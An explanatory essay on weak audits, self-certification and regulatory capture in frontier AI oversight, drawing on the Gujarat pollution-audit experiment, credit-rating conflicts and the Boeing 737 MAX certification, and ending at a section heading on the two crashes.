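# Weak audits, self-certification and regulatory capture in the oversight of frontier AI

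## What audits, self-certification and regulatory capture are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Oversight includes the companies' own tests and their published policies for acting on the results, outside specialists' reviews of some of that work, and laws applied by government agencies. Any of these can be in place and still achieve little. An audit is weak if, for example, the auditor sees only what the company decides to show. Self-certification is unchecked when a company declares that it meets a standard and nobody verifies the claim. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it exists to restrain. Researchers have studied these failures mostly in older industries such as railways, aviation and finance.

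*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier AI while its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. Because the best systems keep improving, a model can drop out of this category without changing. The paper defines the frontier by capability rather than by measures such as computing power or research spending, because capability bears more directly on risk.

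### Audits, evaluations and the people who do them

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Someone gives the model two hundred hacking exercises, say, and counts how many it completes. An audit is a check of a company's claims, systems or conduct against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor who had the hacking scores in hand would still have most of the work to do. Did the company run the tests that its policy promised? Did it test the same model that it later sold? Did a high score trigger the safeguards that the policy called for? An evaluation can supply evidence for an audit, but it answers none of these questions by itself. (Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues stretch "evaluation" to cover the study of organisations as well as models, and they keep "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true.)

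Who does the assessing also matters. In first-party assessment, a company assesses itself, as when a developer tests its new model for help with making biological weapons and publishes the scores. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a stake in the company, usually as a customer. A hospital that inspects a supplier's diagnostic software before buying it, for example, wants accurate findings for its own use and has no duty to publish them. In third-party assessment, the assessor is an outsider with no stake in the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did this when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

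Self-certification goes beyond first-party assessment because others accept the company's declaration that it meets a standard without outside confirmation. For example, a toy maker signs a statement that its toys meet the safety rules, and shops rely on that statement when they sell them. Under delegated certification, a regulator authorises the company's own staff to approve its products, as the American aviation regulator did with Boeing's 737 MAX. These employees act with the authority of the state while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Brundage and colleagues reviewed several industries and conclude that both arrangements create dangerous conflicts of interest.

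### Why an auditor may be lenient

An outside auditor has a stake in the result if anything they want depends on the company. In many industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who reports problems may not get next year's contract.

Let V be the value of the future fees that the auditor expects from the client, and r the chance that an adverse report loses the client. Honesty about a bad finding then costs the auditor r × V on average. Let d be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and P the penalty that follows, which might be a fine, a lawsuit or the departure of other clients. Leniency costs d × P on average. An auditor who looks only at the money will go easy on the client when

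r × V > d × P

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client's future fees are worth $2 million (V) and an adverse report has an even chance of losing them (r = 0.5). The expected cost of honesty is then $1 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed (d = 0.05) and the penalty is $10 million (P), the expected cost of leniency is $0.5 million. The auditor is $0.5 million better off being lenient, even though the penalty is five times the value of the future fees.

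Suppose a regulator re-inspects a share of the audited companies (a "back-check") and d rises to 0.3. The expected penalty for leniency rises to $3 million while the expected gain stays at $1 million, so the auditor does better by being honest. This is true whenever d is above 0.1. Alternatively, d could stay at its original value while r falls to zero, perhaps because a public body assigns and pays the auditors, so clients cannot drop them. Leniency then gains the auditor nothing and still carries an expected penalty of $0.5 million. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat targeted both the expected penalty and the gain from leniency.

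On these numbers, raising the penalty is the least practical remedy, though it looks the simplest. With d at 0.05, P would have to exceed $20 million for honesty to be more profitable, but an auditing firm cannot lose more than it owns. If a $10 million fine would ruin a small firm, a $20 million fine will not deter it any more.

The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which many auditors have. It also treats leniency as a single choice, but auditors can be lenient to different degrees, such as by narrowing the scope, using gentler wording or never proposing a test. Still, the model identifies factors that matter. Brundage and colleagues trace the failures at Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, to auditors who earned most of their revenue from a small number of large clients, which made V very large. They also report that evaluators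 of frontier AI depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. V therefore need not be a fee, since a non-profit that takes no money from a developer still loses its work if the developer stops providing models. And d may be tiny in this industry, because so much of the evidence is confidential that few people could contradict a lenient report.

Similar reasoning applies inside a government agency. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a regulator whose experts collect evidence about a firm and can sometimes hide it. The policymaker can pay experts a bonus for reporting what they find, and can ban them from joining the firm afterwards so that the firm cannot tempt them with a job.

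### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Cash subsidies are the least attractive because they draw in new firms that take a share.

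Stigler's main example was the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. Concern for the road surface can hardly explain that difference. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways hauled freight longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

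Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated the phrase with it ever since. Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the research that followed in *Regulatory Capture*. In the narrow sense he describes, capture happens when regulated firms manipulate the agencies meant to control them. His review covers several routes to capture, including revolving doors (officials moving to or from jobs in the industry), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure.

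The simplest route to regulatory capture is material reward. Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that outright bribery is probably rare in the United States and that unspoken bargains over campaign money or later employment are more typical. Threats also work through self-interest, since an official who expects a lawsuit or a political attack may back off.

A regulator of a complicated industry needs facts that only the industry has, and whoever supplies those facts has some influence over the rule. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled this situation, and Moss and Carpenter caution from his result that policy may tilt towards industry even when regulators are honestly pursuing the public interest, and that the tilted policy may still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation at all. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, doubts the model's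 assumptions that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do and that an agency could learn the truth if it spent enough. The first assumption looks especially doubtful for frontier AI, where developers are themselves unsure what a new AI model can do. This dependence can fairly be called "information capture", but it does not by itself show that anyone has distorted a rule.

Capture can also happen through a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Regulators may identify with the people they regulate, defer to executives of high standing, or go easy on someone they meet every week. They can come to believe that what suits the industry is good for the public without anyone offering them anything. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) pursues a cultural account of this sort through an ethnographic study of digital trade rules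 in international agreements. Li also observes that social scientists have struggled to identify capture empirically. Cultural capture is probably the hardest kind to identify, because the captured officials sincerely believe they are serving the public.

Stigler described industries that wanted more regulation to keep rivals out, but industries today more often want less. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get rules loosened or enforcement relaxed below the level that would serve the public interest. One of its examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

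People draw opposite lessons from regulatory capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites Stigler to argue against new laws written specially for AI, because the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm. This is a serious argument if capture usually makes regulation not worth having, but Moss and Carpenter think it seldom does. In their formula, B is the benefits of a regulation, K is its ordinary costs and C is the loss that capture inflicts. Capture is weak if B − K − C stays above the level at which the regulation is worth having, and strong if it falls below. With invented figures of B = 10, K = 4 and C = 3, and a cut-off of zero, the captured rule still leaves the public 3 better off, so it makes more sense to reduce C than to repeal the rule. If C were 8, the rule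 would do net harm and would need to be replaced or repealed.

### What it takes to prove capture

Accusations of capture are easy to make, because almost every rule benefits some firm. Carpenter and Moss therefore set three requirements for anyone who makes one. The accuser must define the public interest specifically enough that they could be proved wrong. They must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted on that intention effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

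Lobbying alone meets only part of the last requirement. Suppose a legislature debates a bill that would subject AI companies to outside audits. The companies lobby against it, and the law that passes contains no audits. Everyone knows what the companies wanted and what they did. But the accuser still has to argue that audits would have served the public, which is open to dispute if hardly any competent auditors exist. The accuser also has to show that the lobbying caused the change. The sponsor may have dropped the clause to save money, the governor may have already objected to it, or the companies may have had the better argument. Wallach complains that one chapter of the capture book gives no way to distinguish a business that captures an agency from one that wins an argument legitimately. Stronger evidence would include successive drafts, correspondence, and testimony about why the text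 changed when it did.

Some well-known examples of capture look weaker when examined this way. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later economists attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and, according to Moss and Carpenter, found essentially no evidence of improper influence. They also found that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Wallach adds that broadcasters were split, and that some of the strongest support for expansion came from among them. The evidence is more mixed for the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Its officials took bribes and excessive gifts from the industry, but Christopher Carrigan showed that the agency's preference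 for production over caution had broad public backing, so it was largely doing what voters and legislators had asked of it.

The standard for proving capture may be too strict. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, as probably the closest to a proven case, but they concede that even there, proof of the industry's part remains elusive. They accept that their test will miss some real capture, and they think false accusations are the more common error. Kwak recognises that capture through shared outlook may never meet the standard. Failing to prove that an agency is captured does not show that it is independent, and the practical questions of who pays, who hires and who supplies the facts remain open either way.

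### Frontier AI auditing and its levels of assurance

If regulators lack facts of their own, an auditor with real access could supply some, which is part of the case for what Brundage and colleagues call frontier AI auditing. They define it as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

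They want auditors to look at the company as a whole to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, a company may tightly control its flagship product while running a riskier model internally with wider permissions. Or an audit may be accurate when it is done but out of date once an engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool.

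How much a reader can infer from an audit depends on how much the auditor saw and how much they took on trust. The proposal grades this in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, the option of switching off safety filters, some internal information, written statements from the company | Mainly the properties of one system; can catch some honest errors and confirm that real compliance work exists | Feasible, with early pilots |
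| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | How one or more systems and the company's wider practices measure up, with less reliance on its word; still unlikely to catch fraud | Expected in early to mid-2026, given investment in methods and protection of trade secrets |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Risk across the company, including subtle errors, with some protection against deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
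| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full understanding of systems, computing hardware and governance | That no materially significant deception is taking place | Not yet feasible |

The auditor's methods change with its level of access. At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities and reads documents the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company ran them as described, checks whether the audited model is the one in public use, and asks staff how decisions are made in practice, as opposed to how the policy requires them to be made.

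Brundage and colleagues rate the best audits at the end of 2025 at AAL-1, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first to reach that level. They also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. These statements are consistent if a few early examples do not amount to an established practice, and their description of typical assessments supports that reading. Most evaluators had only public access to the models, assessments were one-off, participation was voluntary, and contracts were usually confidential. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR and others work at organisations that also assess AI models, which gives them an interest in the demand for audits and may be a reason to treat the rating with slight caution. However, that interest would tempt them to overstate the quality of current audits, and they instead describe serious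 shortcomings.

They want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1, and they think the leading few should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They think an audit at either level may well find mistakes the company was unaware of, but will probably not detect when the company is lying.

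## Auditors paid by the firms they check: pollution audits in Gujarat and credit ratings

An auditor with full access can still file a false report if the client is paying. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, environmental auditors could enter factories and sample their chimney emissions and wastewater, but they reported only about a third as many violations as an independent team found at the same plants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's regulator changed the auditors' incentives at about half of the plants.

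### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year, because government inspections appeared to be failing. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

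The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and added safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. In practice, hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

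Audit prices were also so low that many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800) to carry out. Plants that reported a payment had paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

### The experiment and its results

The study covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. For the treatment plants, they changed four things, each of which affects the auditor's choice in the leniency model. In that model, r is the chance that the auditor loses the client after an adverse report, V is the value of that client's future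 fees, d is the chance of exposure and P is the penalty.

| Change | How it worked | Effect on the auditor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew each plant's auditor from the licensed firms that had volunteered | The plant could not drop an auditor over a bad report, so r fell to about zero |
| Central payment | A pool of research money paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | The fee no longer depended on the result, and it covered the cost of measuring |
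| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later | Exposure became more likely, so d rose |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter, 35,000 for the least accurate quarter | Inaccuracy now had a known price, so P rose |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reported readings with those somebody else took at the same chimney or outlet soon afterwards.

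The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants below it, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19% there. This is strong evidence that auditors invented readings. If plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, or a captured regulator had set the limit where most plants could just meet it, the colleges' readings would have bunched just below the limit too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because inventing a narrow pass cost less than measuring a comfortable one.

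Across all pollutants in the control group, 56% of back-check readings met the standard. False passes raised that share by 29 percentage points in the auditors' reports. The treatment cut this false reporting by about 80%, but auditors in the treatment group still placed 39% of plants in the suspicious band for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, which let the researchers compare the same firm's reports under each set of terms. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard under the new terms, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

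Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution; the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

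The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Which part of the treatment worked

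Every plant in the treatment group received the same package, so the experiment cannot show what random assignment or back-checks would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else may have changed that season. They also found tentative signs that auditors in the control group reported more accurately after a recent back-check.

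The leniency model helps to explain why the parts might depend on one another, provided that it includes the cost of doing the work. Let E be the money that an auditor saves by inventing readings. The auditor then gains from a false report when

r × V + E > d × P

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of travel, samples and laboratory work at about 26,000 rupees per audit, which is a fair estimate of E. Random assignment removes r × V but not E, so an auditor who expects no checks can still collect the fee without visiting the plant. Back-checks without random assignment raise d, but a plant can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring them. Raising the fee alone only increases the amount a dishonest auditor keeps.

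Back-checks are more likely to catch an auditor who lies often. If each visit has a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them back-checked. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of lying, but an auditor whose readings are consistently too low is easy to spot.

The bonus cannot fully explain why auditors in the treatment group reported higher pollution. The gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500 rupees, less than the 26,000 an auditor could save by measuring nothing. The auditors were also already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before the bonus existed. They probably feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence, a possibility the researchers also raise.

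The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal new forms of cheating, such as collusion between auditors and the people who back-check them.

### How bond issuers came to pay for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies face the same conflict of interest in a much larger market. A credit rating is a graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. *The Value of Ratings*, by Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, traces the first ratings of corporate securities to John Moody's 1909 book on railway bonds. For decades, investors paid the agencies. Moody's switched to charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. A common explanation is that cheap photocopying let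 investors share ratings without paying for them.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the four-year gap between the two switches to compare Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The researchers put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for two kinds of bond: those likely to bring in higher fees, where it had more to gain, and those of lower credit quality, where the issuer had more reason to push.

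Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014) studied the same switches and found that the more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher future profits. He attributes this to the better access to private information that an agency gets from a contract with the issuer. He also reports, in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), that these agencies became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. This makes Jiang and colleagues' study harder to interpret, because they found S&P's ratings rising for weaker companies, where private information may matter most. Payment by issuers in the 1970s may have both improved the agencies' information and increased the pressure on them to give high ratings.

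Charging investors would not remove the conflict either, because an investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that such preferences bias ratings, though less when the rated company has sophisticated investors.

### Ratings of complex securities before 2008

The evidence of leniency is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were at the centre of the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A bank makes a CDO by pooling loans, bonds or mortgage-backed securities and selling slices of the pool, called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so they lose money only if a great many of the assets fail together. Whether that tranche deserves a AAA rating therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how likely the assets are to default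 together.

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the assumptions of two teams inside one of the three leading agencies. The ratings team dealt with the banks and assigned each CDO's rating. The surveillance team monitored the CDO afterwards and had less reason to please anyone. Both teams used the same model, so any difference in their results had to come from their inputs.

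The sample contained 355 CDOs, issued between 2002 and 2007, for which the surveillance team had reported within 180 days of the rating. On average, the surveillance team assumed about 15% more correlation between defaults than the ratings team had. In 37% of the CDOs it rated the underlying assets at least one notch worse than the ratings team had, and in only 10% at least one notch better. By the surveillance team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had an AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for AAA, but the agency had not downgraded those tranches.

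Later downgrades supported the surveillance team's estimates. They tended to be worse the more the ratings team had underestimated correlation. The differences between the teams also appeared before 2007 and in CDOs whose pools were complete or nearly complete when the agency rated them, so neither the mortgage crash nor later additions to the pool can fully explain them. The surveillance analysts may have been better at the job, but Griffin and Tang report a common perception that the ratings team was better paid and had more staff. The surveillance team's work was in effect a back-check on the agency's ratings, and the agency did not act on the results.

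A larger study by Griffin and Tang (2012), *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a bigger AAA tranche than its main model supported. In their working paper, the excess averaged 12.1%. CDOs that received larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

### Rating shopping

An issuer that chooses its rater can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bank is selling a $100 million pool and wants as much of it as possible rated AAA, because investors pay more for AAA.

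1. The bank shows the pool to three agencies. They estimate that $70 million, $75 million and $80 million of it deserve AAA.
2. The bank hires the third agency and pays its fee. The other two earn little or nothing, and investors never see their estimates.
3. If the right answer was $75 million, the published rating covers $5 million too much. The three estimates were correct on average, but the bank published only the highest.
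4. The two losing agencies learn that caution costs them business. On the next deal they loosen their assumptions.

The first three steps are rating shopping. The fourth is rating catering, which is more harmful because it removes the stricter opinions altogether. The economist Keller Scholl describes the same process in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, where he writes that if one agency doubted a bank's package, the bank would take it to a more compliant one.

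Researchers disagree about how much shopping and catering occurred before the crisis. If issuers shop, a tranche with a single rating should be riskier, because the missing ratings were probably worse. *The Credit Rating Crisis* gives some support for this, reporting that among CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans, tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one rating. It also reports that each agency adjusted its results upwards when its competitor had more lenient assumptions, which looks like catering. The two papers measured different outcomes, and both practices may well have been common.

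One remedy is to pay rating agencies whether or not they win the deal. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment up front. An agency then loses less money on the current deal if it gives a strict opinion, but the bank can still take its next deal to another agency.

A more radical proposal would have taken the choice away from issuers. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that would assign an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. The final law, the Dodd–Frank Act, instead required the SEC to study the idea and make rules if it judged them necessary. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never created the board. After the accounting scandals of the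 early 2000s, three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt that idea either.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

The standard defence of these markets is that an auditor's main asset is its credibility. If investors stop believing an agency's ratings, issuers have no reason to buy them, so no single fee should be worth the risk. In the leniency model, reputation makes P very large. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out the reputation argument for rating agencies and notes that several studies contradict it.

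The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen is evidence both for and against the idea that reputation keeps auditors honest. Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees, and according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, it ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's clients left and the firm broke up. Yet the risk of destroying the firm did not deter the people handling the Enron account. They may have thought exposure unlikely, or cared more about their own income from a large client than about a risk spread across the whole firm. Lost reputation may also not fully explain the collapse, since federal prosecutors had charged Andersen with obstructing justice.

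Such a collapse may be less likely now. Scholl argues that governments have avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few remain, and notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. Having so few large firms can therefore weaken the penalty, even though a large firm has a more valuable reputation to protect.

There is some evidence that auditors in Gujarat benefited from a reputation for accuracy. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms working under the old system. Fifteen reported less pollution than the back-checks found, but a few were close to accurate and stayed in business. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be chance. Its clients also faced about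 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers think cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to signal to the regulator that they would comply. If so, reputation sustains a small market for honest audits among cleaner plants, while dirtier plants keep buying lenient ones.

The evidence from credit ratings is less favourable. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings but did not default less often. Investors had partly noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds, but the favourable ratings continued. In research described in the journal Review of Finance, agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of security was earning them the most at the time.

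### How far the lessons apply to AI

Some claims about AI models can be re-checked much like a chimney reading. If a company's auditor reports that a model completed 40 of 200 hacking exercises, a second team can back-check the score by running the same exercises, which could expose an invented result. The team would need the same version of the model with the same tools and settings, and enough attempts to average out chance.

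Many of the important conclusions are judgements that can't be checked against a numerical legal limit such as 150 milligrams. An auditor may have to decide whether a company's safeguards reduce the risk of biological misuse to an acceptable level. Two honest experts could disagree, so a second opinion that differs from the first does not show that the first auditor was lenient. As a result, d may remain low however many re-checks a regulator orders.

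If the first auditor reports no sign of a dangerous ability and a second team gets the model to demonstrate it, the back-check clearly shows that the first auditor missed something. A back-check that also finds nothing is less useful, because both teams may have tried too little.

Credit ratings are more like audits of frontier AI than pollution audits are, because they are also opinions about future events. But thousands of bonds either default or are repaid, so researchers can use that record to judge the rating agencies a few years later. There are far fewer frontier AI models, and nobody would want to judge their auditors by waiting to see whether the most serious harms occur.

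Random assignment is also harder in frontier AI because there are only a handful of companies and few qualified auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms in each year of the study. In AI, an auditor can expect to be assigned the same company again soon. Even an auditor with a guaranteed fee would depend on the company for access.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay assessors, so that AI companies would at least no longer pay them directly. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest, and an independent non-profit would run the fund. The fund resembles Gujarat's central pool. The proposal would also rotate assessors and provide a protected channel for reporting interference.

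Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make private auditors improve their methods. The same objection applies to proposals for the state to assign AI auditors. A bonus like Gujarat's could partly answer it, because auditors who cannot compete for clients can still compete on accuracy, for higher pay or more assignments. That would work for test scores that a second team can reproduce, but rewarding accurate judgements about risk would first require an agreed way to measure their accuracy.

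## Certification delegated to the manufacturer: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, delegates much of its safety certification to the aircraft manufacturers' own employees. This arrangement is less independent than the one in Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire an outside firm. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this delegated system in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

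### How the FAA delegates approvals

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. It used to appoint them one by one, and each had a regular contact at the FAA. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which it authorises a company instead. An experienced company then appoints the staff who act for the FAA, with little involvement from the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives", whom it chose, supervised and paid.

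An authorised representative can decide that a part or system meets the FAA's rules. The FAA is supposed to keep the decisions on safety-critical and novel designs, review the delegated work according to risk, and issue the final certificate. But it can delegate more as a project goes on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

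Representatives could not freely take their doubts to the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that they had to try to settle a problem inside Boeing first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give Boeing's certification unit a summary of the conversation. (The FAA set up this review after the crashes. A former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, led a team from the FAA, the space agency NASA and nine other aviation authorities.)

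### MCAS and what the FAA knew about it

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements. A military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of MCAS, which was one reason Boeing's engineers did not consider the system new.

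Manufacturers rate a system's possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more severe ratings require stronger protection. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic.

The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Federal guidance allowed them four seconds. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

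In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, because flight tests had shown poor handling near a stall, and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update the safety assessment, which stopped at Revision C of the software requirements. Revision C had only high-speed settings. Revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing considered high speed the critical case. It also reasoned that repeated unwanted activations were no worse than one, since the pilots would rebalance the aircraft after each.

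The committee's findings show how little of this reached the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic | No evidence that any of the four representatives who knew passed it on |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra cost, certification work and training; a representative agreed | No evidence that the representative passed it on |
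| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful MCAS; hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA approved the removal, but the officials responsible learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the FAA |

The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. A closer reading of Boeing's submissions might not have been enough, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they would not have shown FAA engineers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. Some FAA staff may have been briefed, but the review team could not see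 what the briefings contained. The team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Boeing's representatives had noticed the most important weaknesses. In 2015, one also asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. This knowledge was not shared outside the company, though the committee accepts that not every failure to share it broke an FAA rule.

### The two crashes

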